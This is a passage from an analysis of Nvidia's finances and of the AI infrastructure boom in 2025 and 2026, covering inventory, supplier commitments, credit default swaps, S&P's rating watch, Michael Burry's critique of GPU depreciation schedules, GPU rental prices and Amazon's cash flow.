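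The delay reduced the cash Nvidia took in. Between the April and July quarters, its net income rose slightly, from $58.3 billion to $59.7 billion, but its cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion. The largest reason was a $22.3 billion increase in unpaid bills. In the July quarter, Nvidia also spent $15.8 billion on shares in other companies, returned about $26 billion to its own shareholders and raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt. It still had more cash and debt securities ($56.6 billion) than debt ($33.4 billion), but it was borrowing while giving customers longer to pay, which it had not needed to do a year earlier.

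### Does growing inventory contradict "sold out"?

In November 2025 Nvidia reported that its inventory had grown by 32% in three months, to $19.8 billion. On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said cloud providers were sold out. Critics asked how Nvidia could have both a shortage and growing inventory.

Part of the answer is that the two statements concern different things. Kress meant that cloud companies had rented out the GPUs they owned. Nvidia's inventory consists of goods it has not yet sold to them, many of them unfinished. The split in NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter shows where the growth came from:

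| | January 2025 | October 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.4bn | $4.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Work in progress | $3.4bn | $8.7bn | $5.3bn |
| Finished goods | $3.3bn | $6.8bn | $3.5bn |
| Total | $10.1bn | $19.8bn | $9.7bn |

More than half of the increase in inventory was work in progress. A maker of complex machines needs more unfinished product when it expects to ship more. Nvidia gave the same explanation, saying it was buying parts with long delivery times, meeting demand for its Blackwell chips and preparing for later designs.

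The critics have a better argument about finished goods, which doubled in nine months while quarterly revenue rose by about 45%. Some of these goods were probably on their way to buyers or waiting for other parts of a server, but the accounts don't separate them from goods without a buyer.

Later sales were evidence against the critics' view. Revenue rose in each of the next four quarters and had doubled by October 2026. By July 2026 inventory had grown another 60%, almost exactly as fast as the cost of the goods Nvidia was selling, so the company still held 119 days' worth of stock. If customers had not wanted that stock, the number of days would normally have risen.

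According to Game Industry Library, Nvidia set aside $3.6 billion for inventory write-downs in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from $876 million a year earlier. Most of it came from American export restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In the third quarter, the amount set aside rose much less than inventory did, from $322 million a year earlier to $378 million.

Unused chips can also pile up after Nvidia has sold them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's problem was a shortage of powered buildings and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. Microsoft would count those chips as its own equipment, so they would not appear in Nvidia's inventory. Low inventory at Nvidia therefore does not prove that its customers are using all the chips they have bought.

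### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised its suppliers, have grown much faster than its inventory. They stood at $50 billion in October 2025, $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* put them at $390 billion in October.

These commitments oblige Nvidia to buy memory, chip production and other inputs for its products, not to cover customers' debts, so headlines that call this sum "guarantees" are wrong. The two kinds of promise are often added together. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a combined $540 billion for commitments to suppliers and customers. Subtracting the $390 billion of supplier commitments leaves $150 billion, which matches the total of the $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of neocloud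 commitments in Nvidia's filings.

The supply commitments also carry a large risk. In October 2025, Nvidia's cost of goods was about $61 billion a year, so commitments of $50 billion covered ten months of production. A year later the cost was about $117 billion a year, and commitments of $390 billion covered more than three years. If production grew by 70%, they would still cover about two years. Higher prices for parts account for some of the increase, and Nvidia has agreed to buy some of these supplies years ahead.

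Colliander (2026), in *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, calculated in August that Nvidia's purchase commitments had grown fortyfold in three years. He also pointed out that Nvidia's auditor had called this area the hardest judgment in its audit. The auditor must assess Nvidia's own demand forecast to decide whether the company should record a loss on goods it has promised to buy.

Optimists can reasonably treat the commitments as a sign of confidence, since Nvidia sees its customers' plans before anyone else does and would not risk $390 billion on orders it thought were imaginary. But those plans are still forecasts, and suppliers have been badly wrong about such forecasts before. During the telecom boom, the networking equipment maker Cisco ordered parts far ahead because it couldn't keep up with demand. In early 2001 its quarterly revenue fell by about 30%, and it wrote off more than $2 billion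 of inventory. Nvidia made a smaller mistake of the same kind in 2022, when demand for its gaming chips dropped and it took a charge of more than $1 billion.

Supply commitments are evidence of what Nvidia expects to sell, and they make a fall in demand more expensive for the company. They add little independent evidence about AI users, because Nvidia bases them largely on the same customer forecasts that drive its revenue.

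### The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt

Lenders and traders price these risks through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. On July 27, 2026, the price of five-year swaps on Nvidia's debt rose by about 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to a record of about 82. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost about $82,000 a year.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, connected the rise in the swaps to fears of circular financing, a criticism that Huang called "ridiculous." The $750 billion combined a partnership of more than $500 billion with South Korea's SK Group and a guarantee of about $250 billion that, according to news reports, Nvidia might provide for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The Ohio guarantee that Nvidia signed in August was less than half the reported amount.

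If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a yearly insurance premium of 0.82% corresponds to a default risk of roughly 1.4% a year (0.82 ÷ 0.6), or almost 7% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit for bearing it.

The market was also new. Traders had dealt actively in Nvidia's contracts only since November 2025, and some may have bought them as protection against a fall in the whole AI sector. Prices for contracts on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom reportedly also reached records around the same time. Oracle's was 215 basis points, far above Nvidia's, after S&P cut its rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Credit traders evidently worried about Nvidia's deals, but less than they worried about Oracle, a customer that was borrowing heavily to build data centers.

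On November 25, S&P placed Nvidia's AA rating, the third highest, on watch for a possible downgrade for a different reason. Huang had resigned as chief executive and returned less than two weeks later. According to Slashdot's *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised* (2026), S&P said this had exposed weak governance and that the long service of some directors "may have compromised their independence."

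S&P has threatened to downgrade Nvidia but has not done so. trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026) correctly reports the threat, but the same article also circulated under a title announcing a downgrade. S&P said it could act within 90 days and expected to lower the rating by no more than one step unless investigations or new disclosures did further damage. Moody's left its Aa1 rating and stable outlook unchanged.

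S&P did not base its watch on Nvidia's rating on the company's guarantees, unpaid bills or sales, so the watch doesn't support the circular financing critique. Even after a one-step cut, Nvidia would have a stronger rating than most of the companies it supports, and its promises would still help them borrow. Huang's return matters more to the argument because, without a new chief executive, Baker's prediction of falling sales can't be tested.

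## What depreciation schedules and GPU rental prices show

Objections about loans and guarantees apply less to hyperscalers, which pay for many of their chips from their own profits. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that hyperscalers overstate those profits by overestimating how long their chips will last.

### Burry's $176 billion estimate

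A company that buys a server spreads the price over the server's useful life, and the share it counts as a cost each year is the depreciation. A longer life means a smaller yearly cost and a higher reported profit.

In November 2025 Burry complained on X that hyperscalers were lengthening useful lives in their depreciation schedules while buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (quoted in Saxo, 2025). As Usvyatsky (2025) summarizes Burry's argument in *Depreciation of GPUs*, the chips have a real economic life of two to three years, but the companies spread their cost over five or six.

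Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his estimate that in 2028 Oracle would overstate its profit by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

Burry's post included the product cycle, the period and the totals, but not his spending forecast for each company, the share of that spending he counted as chips, or the exact useful life he used in place of each company's own. He has since written about the subject at more length in a paid newsletter.

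Outsiders can still get near Burry's total. The newsletter writer Friedman did so by assuming more than $600 billion of GPU purchases and comparing a three-year life with a six-year one. If hyperscalers buy $200 billion of GPUs in each of the three years, depreciating each year's purchase over three years instead of six adds about $33 billion to annual expenses. The added expense grows from $33 billion in 2026 to $67 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. It totals $200 billion if the companies buy everything on January 1 of each year, or $150 billion if they buy evenly through the year, and Burry's figure lies between the two.

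Burry's total depends heavily on spending, which has grown since he made his estimate. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate of $650 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. If half of that went to servers, and the companies spent the same amount in 2027 and 2028, the same method would give a total of $244 billion to $325 billion. So if Burry is right about how long chips last, his estimate is probably too low.

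### Why growth hides the cost

Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang*, gives the example of a $10 billion purchase. Annual depreciation is $1.67 billion if the purchase is spread over six years and $3.33 billion if it is spread over three. The six-year schedule therefore adds $1.67 billion to profit in each of the first three years. It lowers profit by the same amount in each of the next three, when the shorter schedule would have no depreciation left to record, so total profit over the six years is the same.

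A company that keeps buying more can put off the reversal. Here purchases double every year (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Year | Purchases | Depreciation over six years | Depreciation over three years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 25.0 | 46.7 | 21.7 |

In year four, the effect of the first purchase has begun to reverse, but the later purchases are so much larger that the gap still grows. If the company then stopped buying, the gap would shrink to $1.7 billion by year six. In year seven, the company would record $23.3 billion of depreciation that it would already have recorded on the shorter schedule. If it instead kept buying $80 billion a year, depreciation would eventually settle at $80 billion a year on both schedules. A longer useful life therefore raises reported profits mainly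 while spending is growing quickly, as it is now.

Companies also don't start depreciating equipment until they put it into service, and the National Law Review reports that hyperscalers have more than $100 billion of assets still under construction. Jim Morrow, an investor who shares Burry's view, told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs that don't yet have electricity lose $1 billion of value a month. That may be a fair estimate of the economic loss, but under these rules the loss doesn't reduce profit until the companies put the GPUs into service.

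### What the companies assume

Every hyperscaler now depreciates at least some of its servers over a longer period than it did in 2021. The table lists the periods each company used in a recent set of annual accounts.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Accounts | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | 2025 | 4 to 5 years in 2022, 5 to 6 in 2024, back to 5 for some in 2025 |
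| Meta | 5.5 years for most | 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Fiscal 2026 | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 2024 | 4 to 6 years in 2023 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Fiscal 2025 | 4 to 5 years in fiscal 2023, 5 to 6 in fiscal 2025 |

In January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers and networking equipment, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to faster technological change, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning." The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation that year. Amazon's earlier move from five to six years had reduced depreciation by $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

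Amazon kept most of its servers and networking gear on their old depreciation schedule. Shortening the life of $30 of equipment from six years to five adds at least $1 a year of depreciation, so Amazon's change covered at most about $42 billion of equipment. Its servers and networking gear had cost $113 billion at the start of 2025 and $172 billion at the end, according to the filings site edgar.tools.

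Meta extended the useful life of its servers from 5 to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or about 4%, according to the figures in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Microsoft's policy is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell where its GPUs fall in the range of two to six years quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

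Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting, rejects the word fraud. She points out that managers estimate an asset's useful life, auditors review the estimate, and a company that revises it adjusts future years without correcting past ones. She adds that companies mostly chose the longer lives when ordinary processors dominated their data centers. She thinks it is fair to criticize them for not reconsidering as GPUs took over, and she expects those using six years to follow Amazon.

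*The Economist* estimated in September 2025 that a three-year life for servers would cut the combined yearly pre-tax profits of five hyperscalers by $26 billion, or about 8%. The effect would be larger now. Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose by 66% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to $7.3 billion, while its revenue rose by 28%. If that depreciation had been doubled, AWS would still have made a profit, but its operating margin would have fallen from 38% to 18%. That calculation overstates the effect of halving server lives, because part of the depreciation is on buildings.

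### How long a chip is worth running

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when a newer chip could make better use of the same electricity and space. Its accounting life is a company's forecast of how long it will use the chip, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same model.

Burry's product cycle is the time until Nvidia sells a better chip. The better chip shortens the old one's economic life only if it lowers the old one's rental price far enough.

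Nvidia replied to Burry in the memo it sent to analysts in November 2025. According to Dubach's *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia defended useful lives of four to six years by saying that customers still heavily used the A100, a chip from 2020. Burry answered that he saw Nvidia as the Cisco of this boom, a supplier of real equipment to customers who were overbuilding.

Heavy use shows that the A100 still works and is useful to somebody, but a busy chip can rent for very little. A long contract is better evidence of the chip's value. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed new A100 contracts that run to 2029 (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*), so customers have committed to paying for the chip nine years after its release. A life of two to three years is clearly too short an estimate for these A100s, although CoreWeave's first customers may have paid far more for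 them.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. Whether the accounting is right depends on how much the chips earn in their later years.

### What older chips earn

The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, is the best test of Burry's argument because many of the first ones are now about three years old. Its rental price at first fell about as fast as the argument would suggest. Some cloud providers charged about $8 an hour in 2023, and by late 2024 offers near $2 were common.

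Then rents recovered. In November 2026, 樊 reported in *Sing Tao Daily* that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year. Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, which publishes GPU rental benchmarks, also said rents for some older chips were rising.

The level of GPU rental prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of neocloud transactions, at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction figure is safer to use because customers often pay less than the advertised price.

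Whether $2.74 justifies a six-year life depends on what the chip cost. Take a GPU from the earlier loan example, which cost $40,000 and earns rent for about 7,000 hours a year. After three years on a six-year schedule, $20,000 of its cost remains on the books. To earn that back over the next three years, it needs

$20,000 ÷ (3 × 7,008 hours) ≈ $0.95 per hour

on top of running costs. With the same $0.70 for those, the owner needs an average rent of $1.65. At $2.74 the GPU would earn back the $20,000 in about 17 months. Rents would have to average 40% below October's level for the six-year schedule to prove too slow.

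American accounting rules apply a similar test. Rajgopal explains that a company writes equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and finally selling the equipment is less than its book value. At October's rental prices, H100s with these costs would pass easily.

Resale prices would show the chips' value more directly than rental prices do, because they also reflect how long buyers expect the rental income to last. But the market for used AI chips is thin, as Rajgopal notes, and few reliable prices exist.

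The rent gap between newer and older chips also continues to widen. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose by 28% between May and November 2026, more than rents for the H100 or A100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 2.7 times the advertised October price of an H100, while a B200 draws only about 1.4 times as much power. The two prices come from different weeks and methods, but they suggest that a B200 brings in nearly twice as much rent per unit of electricity. An owner with no spare power may therefore want to replace H100s that are still profitable.

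### Is a shortage holding rents up?

A shortage probably explains much of the rise. Only better software can make a six-year-old chip faster, so a higher rent mostly means that customers can't get enough newer chips. In August Kress told investors that cloud providers were fully using Nvidia's chips and that supply would limit sales until at least January 2028, when fiscal 2028 ends.

Rental contracts suggest that customers expect prices to ease somewhat. In the Silicon Data figures, the B200's price rose by 28% for immediate rental, 22% for a 12-month contract and 14% for a 24-month contract. If the two contracts started at the same price, the second year of the longer one became only about 6% more expensive, compared with 22% for the first year.

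Rents may also be high for reasons that have little to do with end demand. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg cites, argues that H100s stay in use because a few companies spend investors' money to subsidize computing for their users. He puts the real useful life of the latest chips at one to two years. 樊 relayed another possible reason, tight credit. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips might rent old ones instead, so high rents could reflect weak finances as well as strong demand.

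The newest evidence is mixed. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Silicon Data, since a price can slip in late November and still be higher than in May. EconoTimes found that in the week to November 28, rents for the B300, a more expensive Blackwell chip, fell by 5.7%, while rents for the B200, H200 and H100 rose. If new chips were making old ones less valuable, rents for the oldest would normally weaken first.

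Rental prices through 2026 are therefore good evidence that the A100 and H100 have a useful life longer than two to three years. They are much weaker evidence about the chips hyperscalers are buying now, because those chips will be three years old in 2029, when the shortage may be over.

### Nvidia's slide and a book from 1968

On September 27, 2026, Nvidia showed investors a slide that compared the remaining value of its A100, H100 and B200 GPUs with a five-year accelerated depreciation schedule. *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that all three had kept more value than the schedule implied.

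An accelerated schedule is easy to beat because it puts most of the cost in the early years. One common version writes off 40% of the remaining value each year, which leaves 22% of the price after three years. Hyperscalers spread the cost evenly, which leaves 50% after three years on a six-year life. A chip worth 35% of its price at that point would be worth more than under the accelerated schedule but less than on a hyperscaler's books. The slide therefore supports the claim that chips keep some value for years, but it doesn't test the schedules Burry objects to.

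Burry replied with a passage from *The Money Game*, a 1968 book about Wall Street that George Goodman wrote under the name Adam Smith. In the passage, investors in computer-leasing companies insist that the need for computers is almost endless. They dismiss questions about how fast to depreciate the machines as the worries of an older generation.

The leasing companies bought IBM's System/360 computers and often spread the cost over about ten years. After IBM announced the next generation in 1970, rents on the old machines came under downward pressure, and several of the companies later took large write-downs. The parallel is a fair reason to be wary of judging useful lives during a boom, but it doesn't show how long a GPU lasts. So far, the A100 has stayed in use through the arrival of two newer generations. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Quoted a 1968 Book to Answer Nvidia (NVDA)* sensibly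 concludes that the dispute depends on the replacement cycle.

### What shorter lives would mean for Nvidia

A hyperscaler's depreciation schedule doesn't change what Nvidia records for a sale. A longer schedule could increase later sales, because it raises the hyperscaler's reported profits, which supports its share price and makes it easier for executives to defend their spending. Large write-downs would have the opposite effect. But executives see how much their old chips earn, so the published schedule probably misleads them less than it misleads investors.

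If chips really wear out or become obsolete sooner, Nvidia could sell more of them. A cloud company with steady needs replaces twice as many servers a year if they last three years instead of six. Conversely, 박 points out that companies that keep using old GPUs may delay buying replacements.

The cost of computing would rise too. In the H100 example, a GPU that lasts six years must earn $1.65 an hour to cover its price and running costs, before interest, while one that lasts three years must earn $2.60. Users would have to pay 58% more for the same computing, and some would buy less. Chip life matters most when Nvidia's revenue is used to measure end demand, because it determines how much users must eventually pay to justify today's orders.

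Nvidia has a reason to argue that its chips have long useful lives, because lenders accept durable chips more readily as collateral. In September Huang called Nvidia's systems a long-lasting asset that is easy to rent out. Jim Chanos asked why, in that case, Nvidia doesn't rent them out itself. A reasonable answer is that Nvidia earns a high margin by selling its products, gets most of its cash within months and leaves the risk of falling rents to the buyer. Its willingness to sell is therefore not evidence that the buyers will do well.

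### Amazon's cash flow

The useful life a company assigns to its chips affects its reported profit but not its cash, because the company pays for the chips when it buys them and American tax law sets its own depreciation schedules. Free cash flow is therefore unaffected by the dispute over depreciation.

Amazon's cash flow after capital spending has worsened quickly. The company had $14.8 billion left in the 12 months to September 2025, but Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $7.6 billion for the 12 months to June 2026. According to Duprey, the outflow for the 12 months to September 2026 was $42.4 billion, mainly because of AI infrastructure. S&P Global (2026) put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion.

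Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly on its investments in Anthropic. The gains did not bring in a comparable amount of cash. They added far more to that one quarter's profit than any of Amazon's recent changes to its assets' useful lives added to a whole year's profit.

A growing company pays for data centers before they earn anything, so a cash outflow doesn't prove that demand is weak. AWS revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, an increase of about $52 billion at an annual rate. But Amazon is now spending more than its whole business brings in, and it can continue only by drawing on savings, selling investments or borrowing.
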